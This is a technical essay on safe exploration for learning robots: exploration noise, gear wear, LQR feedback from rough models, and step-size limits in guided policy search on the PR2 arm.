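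The code's simpler initial controller, which uses hand-chosen gains, ignores mass and gives every joint the same noise. A two-link arm example in the same code uses the LQR initial controller but sets the motors' effect in the model to zero. Corrections then have no effect in the model, so the calculation also returns equal noise for every joint, and no feedback. This is harmless for a simulated arm, but a user who copied those settings to a real one would remove the feedback that holds it in place.

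It is uncertain which noise was used on the PR2 in 2015. The GPS documentation describes the code as a reimplementation, so it may differ from the code the group used in its experiments. The sentence in the paper might also be a loose description of the LQR calculation, in which the inverse masses do affect the noise, but only through the model. Finn's answer to Ogunmolu, that the cost in this function is only for initialising the controller, doesn't show which noise was used either.

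The uncertainty covers only the first iteration. According to the appendix to Levine and colleagues' paper, all later controllers take their noise from an LQR solution computed from the task's cost function and the model fitted to the robot's own trials. The noise is largest in the directions where extra torque is predicted to harm the score least. The risk of breaking a glass affects the noise only if the cost function has a term for it.

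### How rapid changes wear out gears

A linear-Gaussian controller draws new noise at every time step. At 20 steps a second, the random part of each joint's torque changes sign about ten times a second, or around 250 times over the 25 seconds of a typical first iteration.

Torque reversals wear gears because the teeth have a small gap between them, called backlash. When the torque changes sign, the teeth cross the gap and strike each other on the opposite side. A joint that supports a weight is partly protected, since its motor always pushes in the same direction and the noise only changes how hard it pushes. The PR2's gravity compensation removes most of that steady load. This makes the arm easier to hold but leaves its motors near zero torque, where even weak noise can reverse the torque. If the robot used the printed rule, the largest reversals were also at the wrist, where arms usually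 have their smallest gears.

Wear can be serious for a robot that learns for hours. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, studied Leo, a small two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology. The real Leo learned to walk by first observing a preprogrammed controller and then improving on it. Without that controller, its gearboxes could withstand only five minutes of learning, because the learning algorithm kept commanding large and rapidly changing torques.

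Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared ways of exploring in simulation, to avoid destroying more gears. The simulated robot chose a voltage for each motor about 30 times a second, from seven evenly spaced levels between −10.7 and +10.7 volts. To estimate wear, the researchers added up the damage from every reversal:

$$J = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{45\,N_k}$$

$N_k$ is the number of full back-and-forth load cycles a tooth survives at the torque of reversal $k$. The last gear has 45 teeth and fails when $J$ reaches 1. The formula leaves out damage from falls, which the researchers counted separately.

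They ran each method 50 times. The table gives averages for seven of the nine methods.

| How the robot chose its voltages | Minutes to first gear failure | Gears worn out during learning | Falls | Walking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the action that looked best | 4.4 | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| Same, but 5% of actions random | 4.4 | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Same, with the random 5% close to the previous action | 4.4 | 55 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
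| All actions within one level of the previous one, 5% random | 339 | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| All actions within two levels, 5% random | 73 | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| Best-looking action plus slowly varying noise | 5.2 | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| Same, with the best-looking action within one level | 378 | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

With ordinary random actions, the simulated gears lasted 4.4 minutes, close to the five minutes that the real gears lasted. Limiting every voltage change to one level extended this to 339 minutes. The 95% confidence interval is wide, about 90 to 590 minutes, but even the low end is about twenty times as long as with ordinary random actions. The number of falls rose from 3,529 to 5,099.

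The likely explanation, hypothesized by Koryakovskiy and colleagues, is that a robot about to fall may need to reverse a motor at once. Under the one-level limit, going from full voltage in one direction to full voltage in the other takes six steps, or 0.2 seconds. The limit therefore prevents rapid reversals, which grind the gears but can also keep the robot from falling.

A looser limit did better than ordinary random actions on both gear wear and falls. When the voltage could change by two levels at a time, a full reversal took 0.1 seconds, the gears lasted 73 minutes, and the robot fell 2,962 times. Its average walking score was a little lower, though the confidence intervals overlap. The trade-off between gear wear and falls therefore depends on how strict the limit is, and the strictest limit was best for Leo only if falls did it very little harm.

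The early gear failures came mainly from the actions the program chose deliberately, not the random ones. Early in learning, the program's estimate of the best action is so poor that it jumps between very different voltages from one step to the next. A robot that never took a random action also wore out its first gear in 4.4 minutes, and restricting only the random actions to small changes did not help. Only limits on all the actions, including deliberate ones, made the first gear last much longer.

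With exploration turned off after training, the policy that Leo had learned with ordinary random actions still switched its motors rapidly back and forth, and would have worn out a gear in about 12 minutes. The policy learned under the one-level limit would have taken nearly 700 minutes. The reward favoured fast, energy-efficient walking and had no term for gear wear.

A robot arm on a fixed base does not fall over, but it can also need to reverse suddenly. If the fingertips hit a table, the controller should stop pushing immediately, and a cup that starts to tip needs a quick correction. A limit on torque changes would hardly affect the PR2's gentle hold, because the arm drifts slowly and the spring's pull changes slowly with it. The limit would matter more for the later controllers, which moved the ring onto the peg and pressed it down.

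Wear also depends on how long the robot spends learning. Koryakovskiy (2018), in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, writes that learning on a real system is often more damaging than running an optimal policy, and describes a common assumption that quicker learning therefore reduces damage. He also notes that sharing the work among several robots spreads the damage across them. This reduces the damage to each robot but not the total damage. The PR2's program did well on both measures, with three or four minutes of motion for each contact-rich task. A program that learned more smoothly but took a hundred times as long could still have worn the arm more.

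### Noise that changes slowly

Limiting the change between commands is one way to avoid reversals. Another is to make the noise itself vary slowly, by carrying over part of the previous value:

$$\varepsilon_t = \rho\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma\, z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is a new random number with variance 1, and $\rho$ sets how much of the previous noise carries over. The square root keeps the standard deviation of the noise at $\sigma$. With $\rho = 0$, this is the independent noise of the PR2. With $\rho = 0.9$, a joint's noise changes sign about three times a second at the PR2's command rate, compared with ten times for independent noise.

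The arm also moves further, because successive pushes no longer cancel out so quickly. Over many steps, noise with $\rho = 0.9$ moves a free joint about 4.4 times as far as independent noise of the same size. This helps the robot try a wide range of motions without large torques, but it creates a new danger if there is a glass 1 cm below the gripper. In that case, the engineer has to turn the noise down or stiffen the hold.

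Slow noise also makes the PR2's kind of learning harder. The program estimates the effect of each step's torque, and in the ring task the state included the previous step's torques. With $\rho = 0.9$, most of the current noise is predictable from the previous noise, and only the unpredictable part helps to isolate the effect of the current torque. The error of the estimate rises by a factor of 2.3. If the engineer also reduces the noise by a factor of 4.4 to keep the arm from wandering further than before, the error is ten times as large as with independent noise. Pooling data across time steps would recover some of the lost accuracy. Slow noise is less of a problem for a learner that judges whole motions by their outcome, since it does not need to isolate the effect of each step.

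In Leo's results, the method with by far the most falls, 15,919, added slowly varying noise to every action. Once built up, the noise had a typical size of nearly 5 volts and took about half a minute to fade, so it could push a motor in the same direction for many steps in a row. Koryakovskiy and colleagues had chosen these settings for the best walking score, and the method achieved the highest score of any they tested. However, the gait it learned looked rough on the hardware, with high steps and a foot that swung at 0.87 m/s just before landing, compared with 0.66 m/s after ordinary random exploration.

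When the researchers used the same slow noise on only 5% of the actions, the robot fell 2,098 times, about 40% fewer than with ordinary random actions, while wear and walking score stayed about the same. They concluded that ordinary random actions were a poor choice for a physical robot. The first gear still failed after 4.4 minutes, so slow noise alone did not solve Leo's gear problem.

State-dependent exploration is an older way to get smooth noise. Thomas Rückstieß and colleagues proposed it in 2008, and Antonin Raffin, Jens Kober and Freek Stulp later adapted it to neural-network policies in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. The program draws a set of random weights, keeps them for a while, and computes the noise from them and the robot's current state, so the noise changes smoothly when the state does. Raffin and his colleagues let the program redraw the weights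 every few steps, and trained an elastic, tendon-driven robot, a four-legged robot and a model car directly on hardware.

Applied to the PR2's holding controller, this idea would mean changing the spring and damper at random for a whole trial. Unlike independent noise, this could reverse a joint's spring, so that it pushes the joint away from its starting angle instead of pulling it back. Suppose each joint has a position gain of 20 N·m per radian and the random change has a standard deviation of 10. About one draw in 44 would then reverse the spring, and with seven joints and five trials, the chance of this happening at least once is about 55%. The arm would move smoothly and steadily away from the pose that was supposed to be safe.

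Most arm policies no longer output torques. *Tune to Learn*, by Bronars, Park and Agrawal, describes position controllers as the dominant interface for learned manipulation policies. Such a policy outputs target positions, which a separate controller converts into torques. Exploration noise shifts the target, and the resulting torque depends on the controller's gain. With a gain of 20 N·m per radian, a random shift of 2 degrees in the target causes a sudden torque of 0.7 N·m.

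The gains also determine how the noise is divided among the joints. Engineers who want all the joints to respond equally fast must set each gain in proportion to the joint's effective mass. If every target then receives the same noise in degrees, the torque noise is also proportional to mass. This is the equal-acceleration rule in the table. It gives the shoulder thirty times the wrist's torque noise, whereas the PR2's printed rule gives the shoulder less than a fifth of the wrist's. An engineer who moves a cautious noise setting from a torque-controlled arm to a position-controlled one should recalculate how the noise is divided and check the space around the elbow.

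Position control does not prevent rapid reversals either, because a target that jumps at every command makes the torque jump too. Many current policies output a short sequence of targets at once. If those targets lie on a smooth path, the jumps occur only between sequences. But a robot that finishes each sequence before checking its sensors again is slower to react when it touches something unexpected, much as Leo was slower to catch itself when its voltage could change by only one level at a time.

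## Feedback computed with LQR from a rough linear model

Levine and colleagues used a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering since the 1960s, to calculate the feedback that pulls the PR2's arm back to its starting pose. The engineer supplies a quadratic cost for errors and effort, and a linear model of how the machine responds to its motors. LQR then computes the feedback with the lowest total cost.

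LQR feedback is optimal only for the model it is computed from, and the PR2's crude model treated the arm as seven unconnected flywheels. Feedback from such a model tolerates very large errors in the inertias, mainly because it acts like springs and dampers, but it tolerates some other errors badly.

### How the calculation works

Let $x_t$ be the state measured as a deviation from the start, so that $x_t = 0$ means the arm is at rest in its starting pose. The model and the cost are

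$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( x_t^{\top} Q x_t + u_t^{\top} R u_t \right)$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the arm moves if the motors do nothing, and $B$ describes how the torques $u_t$ change that motion. $Q$ sets the penalty for moving away from the start, and $R$ sets the penalty for using torque. Because the penalties are quadratic, doubling an error quadruples its penalty.

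The calculation starts at the end of the trial and works backwards. A torque at the last step costs effort but has no time to change any state that counts, so the best torque there is zero. One step earlier, a torque can improve only the final state. The calculation finds the best torque for that step, adds up the cost that remains, and moves back another step. If $x^{\top} V_t\, x$ is the lowest possible cost from step $t$ onwards, then $V_T = Q$ and, for each earlier step,

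$$K_t = -\left(R + B^{\top} V_{t+1} B\right)^{-1} B^{\top} V_{t+1} A$$

$$V_t = Q + A^{\top} V_{t+1} \left(A + B K_t\right)$$

The bracket in the first line measures the cost of applying a torque, including the cost of the later deviation it would cause. The term after it measures how much a torque could reduce the cost of the arm's current course. Their ratio gives the gains $K_t$, and the average torque is $K_t x_t$. A computer can calculate the gains for all 100 steps of a five-second trial almost instantly, without data from the robot. Levine and colleagues used the same backward pass for later updates, but with a model fitted to real trials.

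### The model and cost for the PR2

Levine and colleagues built the linear model from the same inverse masses that they used for the noise. For one joint with inertia $m$, a model of this kind is

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \Delta t\,\dot q_t + \frac{\Delta t^2}{2m}\,u_t, \qquad \dot q_{t+1} = \dot q_t + \frac{\Delta t}{m}\,u_t$$

In the linear model, the rate of change of a joint's angle is its speed, and the rate of change of its speed is the torque divided by the inertia. The inertia appears only in that division, so the models of two joints differ only in how much a given torque accelerates them.

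The paper does not print the cost for this first controller. The code that Ogunmolu quoted in 2016 has a setting called stiffness, $s$, and a second one, $s_v$, that scales the penalty on speed. Apart from an overall scale, which doesn't affect the gains, the cost of one joint at one time step is

$$s\,q_t^2 + s\,s_v\,\dot q_t^2 + u_t^2$$

where $q_t$ is the deviation from the starting angle. The gripper's entries probably have zero weight because a model made only of joint inertias cannot predict where the gripper goes. Penalising the joint angles also restrains the gripper indirectly.

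### One joint worked through

When a user had trouble adapting the code to another arm, Levine advised them in Abdalla's thread to start with something simple, such as controlling one joint. The mathematics is also easiest to follow with one joint.

Suppose for a moment that the controller can adjust its torque continuously. With weights $q_1$ on position, $q_2$ on velocity and $r$ on effort, write the remaining cost as $P_{11} q^2 + 2 P_{12}\, q \dot q + P_{22}\, \dot q^2$. Far from the end of the trial these coefficients stop changing, and the backward recursion reduces to two conditions:

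$$P_{12}^2 = m^2 r\, q_1, \qquad P_{22}^2 = m^2 r\,(q_2 + 2P_{12})$$

The position gain is $k_1 = P_{12}/(mr)$ and the velocity gain is $k_2 = P_{22}/(mr)$, which gives

$$k_1 = \sqrt{\frac{q_1}{r}}, \qquad k_2 = \sqrt{\frac{q_2}{r} + 2m\sqrt{\frac{q_1}{r}}}$$

LQR therefore produces a spring and a damper, and the inertia affects only the damper. If every joint has the same weights, as in the published code, every joint gets the same spring, and joints with more inertia get more damping. With $q_2 = 0$, each joint overshoots by about 4% when it returns from a displacement. Someone choosing gains by hand would have to tune the damping of each joint separately to get the same result.

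With $m = 1$ kg·m², $q_1 = 4$, $q_2 = 0$ and $r = 1$, both gains are 2, in N·m per radian of displacement and N·m per radian per second of speed. If a random torque with a standard deviation of 1 N·m, redrawn every 0.05 seconds, also acts on the joint, the standard deviation of the joint's angle reaches about 83° after five seconds without feedback, but levels off at about 4.6° with feedback.

If the gripper is 70 cm from the joint, 4.6° still moves it 5.6 cm, far more than the 1 cm gap to a glass below it. To halve the spread, the engineer has to raise the position weight from 4 to about 25, or halve the noise. LQR computes the optimal feedback for a given set of weights, but a person still has to work out which weights keep the arm clear of the glass.

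The published GPS code also smooths the noise over time by default. According to a comment in the code, this violates an assumption of the controller but might produce smoother motions. Smoothed noise varies more slowly, so it moves the joint further. In this example, the default smoothing raises the spread with feedback from 4.6° to about 12°.

The backward recursion also weakens the feedback near the end of a trial. At 20 commands a second, the gains are about 1.90 and 1.95 for the first three seconds or so, close to the continuous values. They then fall because later corrections have less time to reduce the error enough to justify the control effort. One second before the end, the position gain is about 1.5 and the velocity gain about 1. Both are zero at the last step, so an arm could begin to drift just as the trial finishes. The settings that GPS lists include a separate weight for the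 final step, which an engineer can raise to keep the hold firm.

The same weights give the shoulder and wrist from the earlier noise example the following controllers:

| | Shoulder | Wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed inertia (kg·m²) | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Position gain (N·m per rad) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Velocity gain (N·m per rad/s) | 3.5 | 0.63 |
| Spread with 1 N·m of random torque | 3.5° | 8.4° |
| Lowest true inertia that is stable at 20 Hz | 0.087 | 0.016 |

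The last row is about what happens when the assumed inertia is wrong.

### How wrong the inertia may be

An error in the inertia has the same effect as an error in the gains. If the model uses an inertia of 1 but the true value is 0.5, every torque accelerates the joint twice as much as calculated, which has the same effect as doubling both gains.

LQR is famously tolerant of such errors. Lohmann (2025), in *A Note on Time-Varying Gain in LQR-Design and Kalman-Filtering*, goes through the proof. Suppose the feedback has $c$ times its intended strength. The predicted remaining cost, $\tfrac12 x^{\top} P x$ in his notation, then changes at the rate

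$$\dot V = -\tfrac12\, x^{\top} Q x - \left(c - \tfrac12\right) x^{\top} P B R^{-1} B^{\top} P x$$

As long as $c$ is at least one half, neither term can be positive, and the state settles back to zero. Engineers call this range of $c$ the gain margin. For the single joint, $c$ stays within it if the true inertia is no more than twice the assumed value.

The joint is stable well beyond that range. The position gain $k_1$ acts as a spring, which stores and returns energy, and the velocity gain $k_2$ acts as a damper, which only removes it. For any true inertia $M$, the total energy $\tfrac12 M \dot q^2 + \tfrac12 k_1 q^2$ falls at the rate $k_2 \dot q^2$. With continuous control and no gravity, any positive gains will therefore eventually bring the joint to rest. The same argument works for all seven joints together, including the coupling between them. This is probably the best reason to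 trust a hold based on a crude model, but it has little to do with LQR, since it applies equally to hand-picked gains.

Some machines need stronger feedback than others. One of Lohmann's examples, a positioning system with a springy connection, is stable for any gain above zero. Another, a pendulum balanced upright on a cart, falls over by itself, so feedback that is too weak cannot hold it up.

#### What sampling changes

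The PR2's controller held each torque for 0.05 seconds, so a correction could go on pushing after the error had disappeared.

Suppose the joint with both gains at 2 is turning at speed $v$. The damper applies a torque of $-2v$ for 0.05 seconds, which changes the speed by $-0.1v/M$. With the assumed inertia of 1, the joint slows by 10%. With a true inertia of 0.1 it stops dead. At 0.05 it reverses and turns back at the speed it had before, and below 0.05 it comes back faster each time. The exact condition for stability, including the spring, is

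$$M > \frac{k_2\,\Delta t}{2}$$

provided that $k_2$ is also larger than $k_1 \Delta t/2$. The controller therefore works for any inertia above 0.05, a twentieth of the assumed value. Sampling has cut the upper gain margin from infinity to 20, which is still very generous.

| True inertia (kg·m²; the model assumes 1) | Overshoot on returning from a displacement | Typical speed caused by the random torque |
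|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Unstable: the speed reverses at each command and grows by about 50% | Keeps growing |
| 0.06 | None, but disturbances make it rattle | 65° per second |
| 0.1 | None | 29° per second |
| 1 | 4% | 6.7° per second |
| 4 | 31% | 3.3° per second |
| 10 | 49% | 2.1° per second |

The table leaves out the spread in the joint's angle because that spread levels off at 4.6° in every stable row. A heavier joint moves less with each random torque, but the feedback also takes longer to undo the motion, and the two effects cancel. A wrong estimate of the inertia therefore doesn't make the joint wander further in the long run. Overestimating the inertia makes the joint jittery, while underestimating it makes the joint swing slowly. A joint with four times the assumed inertia takes nearly five seconds to swing from one side to the other, about the length of a trial.

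Lighter joints tolerate less error in their assumed inertia. The shoulder in the earlier table stays stable with a true inertia as low as a thirty-fifth of the assumed value, but the wrist only down to about a sixth. A tool in the gripper adds inertia, and underestimating inertia is safer than overestimating it. The hammer head from the previous section raised the wrist's inertia by 40%, which would increase its overshoot from 4% to about 10%.

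#### What delay changes

Delay makes this worse, because the controller corrects an error that the joint no longer has. If each torque in the single-joint example depends on measurements one command old, the lowest stable inertia rises from 0.05 to about 0.10, and the wrist's margin falls from about six to about three. Lohmann warns that even small delays in sensing or acting can make LQR less robust, as can fast dynamics missing from the model, such as a flexible gear. Estimating part of the state instead of measuring it can eliminate that robustness.

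In Abdalla's thread, Levine advised users who sent torques to their robot from a Python program to time the controller carefully so that it ran at the right rate. If the program pauses for 0.2 seconds to save a file, the last torque acts for four times as long as intended.

Sampling also limits how stiff the hold can be. *Gains for the robots*, a page of tuning notes for the PR2, lists the default position controller gains from April 2010. The joint that swings the shoulder sideways has a position gain of 2,400 and a velocity gain of 18. At 20 commands a second, that position gain would require a velocity gain of at least 60, so with 18 the joint would be unstable whatever its inertia. The PR2's internal control loop runs a thousand times a second, and at that rate a velocity gain of 1.2 is enough. An engineer who wants a much firmer hold therefore needs faster feedback as well as larger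 weights. Even the fast loop had limits, since an earlier set of gains on the same page "generated slight buzzing".

### What the diagonal model leaves out

The usual way to apply LQR to a jointed machine is more careful. In his MIT course notes, Tedrake (2009) writes out the full equations of motion, linearises them around the position to hold, checks that the motors can control the linearised system, and then computes the feedback. The PR2's model omitted nearly all of this, and some of these omissions matter much more than others.

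#### Coupling between joints

The diagonal model ignores the recoil that a torque at the wrist causes in the rest of the arm. Suppose the shoulder and wrist have inertias of 3.0 and 0.1, and the coupling entry in the mass matrix is 0.2. (The coupling value is illustrative and depends on the pose.) If the wrist swings by 30°, the shoulder recoils by 2°, which moves an elbow 40 cm from the shoulder by 1.4 cm.

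This weakens the argument that the PR2's printed noise rule keeps the elbow from moving much. In the example, the wrist's noise accelerates the shoulder about eleven times as much as the shoulder's own noise does. The elbow could still move fairly little, but only if the feedback holds the wrist steady.

Coupling is less of a threat to stability. When the shoulder is free to recoil, the effective inertia at the wrist is 0.087, which is 13% below the assumed value and well within the wrist's stability margin.

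#### Gravity and the held object

A held object affects the arm more through its weight than through its inertia. Suppose the single joint has to hold the arm horizontal with a 300-gram object 70 cm from the joint. The object raises the inertia by 15%, which hardly matters. In the earlier example with a position gain of 20, the weight of such an object made the joint sag by about 6°, but with a gain of 2 the joint sags by 43°. The PR2's counterbalance supports the arm itself but cannot adjust for an object in the gripper.

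When a weight is above the joint, the hold can fail completely. Gravity pulls a 1 kg mass held 30 cm directly above a joint further over with about 2.9 N·m for each radian of lean. A spring of 2 N·m per radian is too weak to stop the mass from toppling, and adding damping only slows the fall.

LQR could have handled this with a better model. The pendulum example in *LQR notes*, from the University of Washington, includes gravity in the matrix $A$. With that term and the same LQR weights, the position gain for the 1 kg mass rises from 2 to about 6.5, enough to hold it upright. The GPS settings also include a constant acceleration for each joint, which can represent a steady load. An engineer who knows the object's weight can enter the acceleration it causes, and the calculation adds a torque to oppose it.

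#### Friction and motor voltages

Friction mostly helps hold the joint in place because it removes energy, but it can also stop the joint short of its starting angle. If the joint needs 0.2 N·m to start moving, a spring of 2 N·m per radian can leave it stuck anywhere within about 6° of the start. The random torques will tend to free it.

The PR2's motor voltages also produced the intended torques only approximately. A joint that delivers 30% less torque than expected has a gain factor of 0.7, which is within the margin. Lohmann shows that each motor can have its own factor of at least one half if the cost weights each motor's effort separately, as the start-up cost does. The same reasoning covers a motor that reaches its limit, if it still delivers at least half the commanded torque. This suggests that inaccurate motors are a bigger problem for learning a precise task than for keeping the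 arm near its start.

#### A reversed sign

The energy argument holds only if the spring pulls the joint back toward its start. If a positive command on a new robot turns one joint in the direction that its sensor records as negative, the spring and the damper both push the joint away from its start. In the single-joint example, an initial error of 1° then grows to about 50° in two seconds.

No gain margin covers a sign error, because the effective gain is negative. An engineer can find it in seconds by testing one joint at a time with very small torques. This check matters more than measuring the arm's inertia carefully, since the inertia estimate could be off by a factor of two with little consequence.

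### A deliberately wrong model

Thorat, Singh and Nayek (2025) used this tolerance in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control*. They wanted a controller that learns to steady a building during an earthquake by pushing on it with a motor. They point out that training on a real structure would begin with random forces, which in their simulation shook the structure far harder than the earthquake alone did.

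Their remedy was to add LQR feedback to the learner's output:

$$u = f_\theta(s) + \alpha\, f_\psi(x, \dot x)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the neural network that learns, $f_\psi$ is the LQR controller, and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the LQR part acted at half strength. To avoid having to measure the structure first, they computed LQR from parameters chosen arbitrarily:

| | Assumed model | Simulated structure |
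|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Damping | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stiffness | 181 | 100 |
| Cubic stiffness | none | 1 |

LQR computed from this model reduced vibration compared with no control. Training then ran for 100 simulated earthquakes of 20 seconds each, with 50 commands a second. Accelerations during training were much lower with the LQR term than with the learner alone. After training, the combination also reduced vibration more than LQR alone and used less force. Thorat and colleagues plot these comparisons over time but give no summary figures for the improvements.

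They describe the model as entirely incorrect, but its errors are harmless. The mass and stiffness are both too high, and these errors nearly cancel in the natural frequency, which is 10.6 radians per second in the model and 10 in the simulated structure, a difference of 6%. The cubic term, which the linear model omits, adds only 1% to the spring force at a displacement of one unit.

The model's negative damping makes the controller safer, even though it looks like the worst mistake. With negative damping, the modeled structure's swaying grows by itself, so LQR has to add enough damping to stop it. For this model, LQR adds damping of at least 1.0, whatever non-negative weights the engineer puts on position and velocity. Adding half of that, 0.5, more than doubles the simulated structure's own damping of 0.4. LQR also never subtracts stiffness here. The result was less surprising than Thorat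 and colleagues suggest, because almost any positive spring and damper would have calmed the structure.

A building also has an advantage over a robot arm because it springs back upright when the motor is off, whereas an arm without gravity compensation falls. The study tried one wrong model on a structure that could move in only one direction, and leaves more complex structures and physical experiments to future work. A harder test for robotics would use an arm with several joints, an unknown object in the gripper and a delay of one or two commands.

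The two projects also used LQR for different lengths of time. In the vibration study, the LQR term stayed in the controller throughout training and kept damping the structure whatever the network did. On the PR2, the program replaced the holding controller after the first iteration, which also removed the spring that pulled the arm back to its starting pose.

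## Limiting how far each update moves the controller

Guided policy search, the PR2's training method, requires each new controller to stay close to the previous one, so the second controller keeps much of the first one's spring-like hold. But the method measures closeness by comparing how probable the same torques are under the two controllers, not how far or fast the arm moves. An update that counts as small can therefore still swing the arm a long way.

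### From one controller to the next

After the first trials, the program fits its linear model for each time step:

$$x_{t+1} \approx F_t x_t + G_t u_t + f_t$$

$F_t$ describes how the state changes on its own, and $G_t$ describes the effect of the torques. In *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics* (2014), Levine and Abbeel found that pooling data across time steps and iterations cut the number of trials per iteration by a factor of four to eight.

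The program then looks for the controller $p$ with the lowest expected cost that stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the controller $\hat p$ that ran the trials:

$$\min_p\; E_p\Big[\sum_{t} \ell(x_t,u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the task's cost at one step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when every possible trial is as likely under the new controller as under the old one. It grows as the new controller makes trials more likely that the old one would rarely have produced.

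To solve this, the program assigns the limit a multiplier, $\eta$, and runs the LQR backward pass with a modified cost, $\ell/\eta - \log \hat p(u_t|x_t)$. The second term is large for torques that the old controller would rarely have chosen. If the result is too far from the old controller, the program raises $\eta$ and tries again. Levine and colleagues needed only three to five attempts in their work on contact-rich skills. Levine and Abbeel suggest accepting a result within 10% of $\varepsilon$, so the limit is approximate.

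Each update is limited because the fitted model is accurate only near the data. After a first iteration in free air, the model predicts that twice the torque gives twice the motion, however far the ring goes, because it doesn't account for the table or peg. Without a limit, LQR would compute torques to carry the ring all the way to its target in one update, even with obstacles in between. Levine and Abbeel warn that large changes quickly lead into "unstable, costly parts of the state space". With a known model, an engineer could test a large step on a computer and shorten it if necessary, but without one, each test requires another trial on the real robot.

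Contact makes the problem worse. If some trials hit an obstacle at a given step and others miss it, the linear model averages the two cases, weighted by how often each occurred. The program then plans for a partial resistance that does not exist.

### What a limit of 1 allows

Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, show how the divergence between two controllers breaks down into time steps. The start state and the physics of the arm are the same for both, so they cancel, leaving a sum of the differences between the torque distributions at each step. For one joint, if the average torque shifts by $\delta$ and the noise keeps its standard deviation $\sigma$, a step contributes

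$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $\varepsilon = 1$ is spread evenly over the 100 steps of a five-second trial, each step may contribute 0.01. The average torque at each step may then shift by up to $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14, standard deviations of the noise.

How far the torque shift moves the arm depends mostly on the feedback. The table uses the single joint from the previous section, with an inertia of 1 kg·m² and a constant torque shift. In the cases with feedback, both gains are 2.

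| Noise deviation | Shift in average torque | Movement with feedback | Movement without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N·m | 0.14 N·m | 4° | 101° |
| 0.1 N·m | 0.014 N·m | 0.4° | 10° |

With feedback, a gripper 70 cm from the joint would move about 5 cm. Without feedback, the same update could swing the arm more than 90°, and a program that used more of the limit early in the trial could reach 117°. On a seven-joint arm, the joints share the limit. If they share it equally, each joint's shift is 0.053 of its noise deviation, which would move the joint in the first row by 1.5° with feedback and 38° without it.

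The table also shows why a robot that starts with little noise learns slowly. Holding the joint 40° from its starting position against the spring takes a torque of 1.4 N·m. With a noise deviation of 1 N·m, the program can reach that torque in ten updates. With 0.1 N·m, it needs a hundred unless it raises $\varepsilon$ or the noise.

The first update also depends on how the holding controller divided its noise among the joints. Under the PR2's printed rule, the wrist gets much more noise than the shoulder. If the program used the whole limit on one joint in the earlier two-joint example, it could move the wrist by about 13° against a position gain of 2, but the shoulder by only about 2°.

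Changes to the feedback also count toward the limit. In the single-joint example with 1 N·m of noise, halving the position gain from 2 to 1 uses about 0.44 of the limit of 1. Removing the spring entirely would take about 4.6, which is too much for one update, but two successive updates could do it. Changes to the noise use up the limit faster. An update that used the whole limit on the noise could raise or lower its standard deviation by only about 10%.

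Because the single limit covers the whole trial, the program could use all of $\varepsilon = 1$ on one time step and shift that torque by 1.4 standard deviations of the noise. *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2017) prevents this by setting a separate limit for each time step. Separate limits would hardly reduce the slow drift in the table, though, because that comes from many small shifts in the same direction.

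### Raising and lowering the limit

In 2014, the program only lowered $\varepsilon$, when an update failed to reduce the cost. A year later, Levine and colleagues introduced a rule that could also raise it. They assumed that the predicted improvement grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the extra cost of relying on an outdated model grows with $\varepsilon^2$. If the program predicted that the cost would fall by $P$ and it actually fell by $A$, the best limit would have been

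$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{P}{P-A}$$

and the program uses this value for the next update. With a predicted fall of 10, the rule gives:

| Actual change in cost | New limit |
|---|---|
| Falls by 9 | 5 times the old one |
| Falls by 6 | 1.25 times |
| Falls by 5 | Unchanged |
| Falls by 2 | 0.63 times |
| Rises by 10 | 0.25 times |

If the cost falls by at least as much as predicted, the formula has no sensible value, so a program that uses it needs a ceiling. Levine and colleagues found that the rule made learning much faster and removed the need to tune the limit by hand. They used a similar check to set the number of trials, adding one when the model's estimate of the cost was far from the measured average and dropping one when the two agreed closely.

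Both adjustments respond to cost rather than danger. An update that makes the arm knock over a bottle on the way to the peg can still reduce the cost by the predicted amount, because the cost function has no term for the bottle. While the arm carries the ring through free air, the linear model predicts its motion well, so $\varepsilon$ tends to grow and the number of trials tends to shrink. The program may therefore take its largest step, based on its fewest trials, just before the ring first touches the peg. A hard collision would probably make the next prediction inaccurate and lower the limit, but only after it has happened.

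### Keeping the neural network off the robot

The early versions of guided policy search had another safeguard. Only the linear-Gaussian controllers ran on the robot during training, and the neural network learned to copy them from the recorded data. Levine and Abbeel call this a "notable safety benefit" when the initial network is unstable, because linear-Gaussian controllers are easier to stabilise than arbitrary policies.

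A half-trained network is risky because its mistakes compound. Levine and colleagues explain in their paper on camera-based policies that a small error takes the robot into a state the training data did not cover, where the network is likely to make further errors. A linear controller can also be wrong far from its data, but if its feedback acts like a spring, the correction grows with the error and points back toward the planned motion.

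If the network is kept off the robot during training, its first trial comes afterward. In the contact-rich experiments this went well. The Lego network placed its block in 42 of 45 attempts, and all three failures were at positions it had trained on. But none of the attempts included a shove in an unfamiliar direction. Ennen, Bresenitz and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search via Generative Motor Reflexes*, point out that such networks are robust only near the motions explored in training and easily become unstable when the robot is disturbed away from them. They instead have the network output the gains and fixed torques of a linear-Gaussian controller, which then computes the torques. This gives the finished policy something like the spring and damper of the PR2's first controller.

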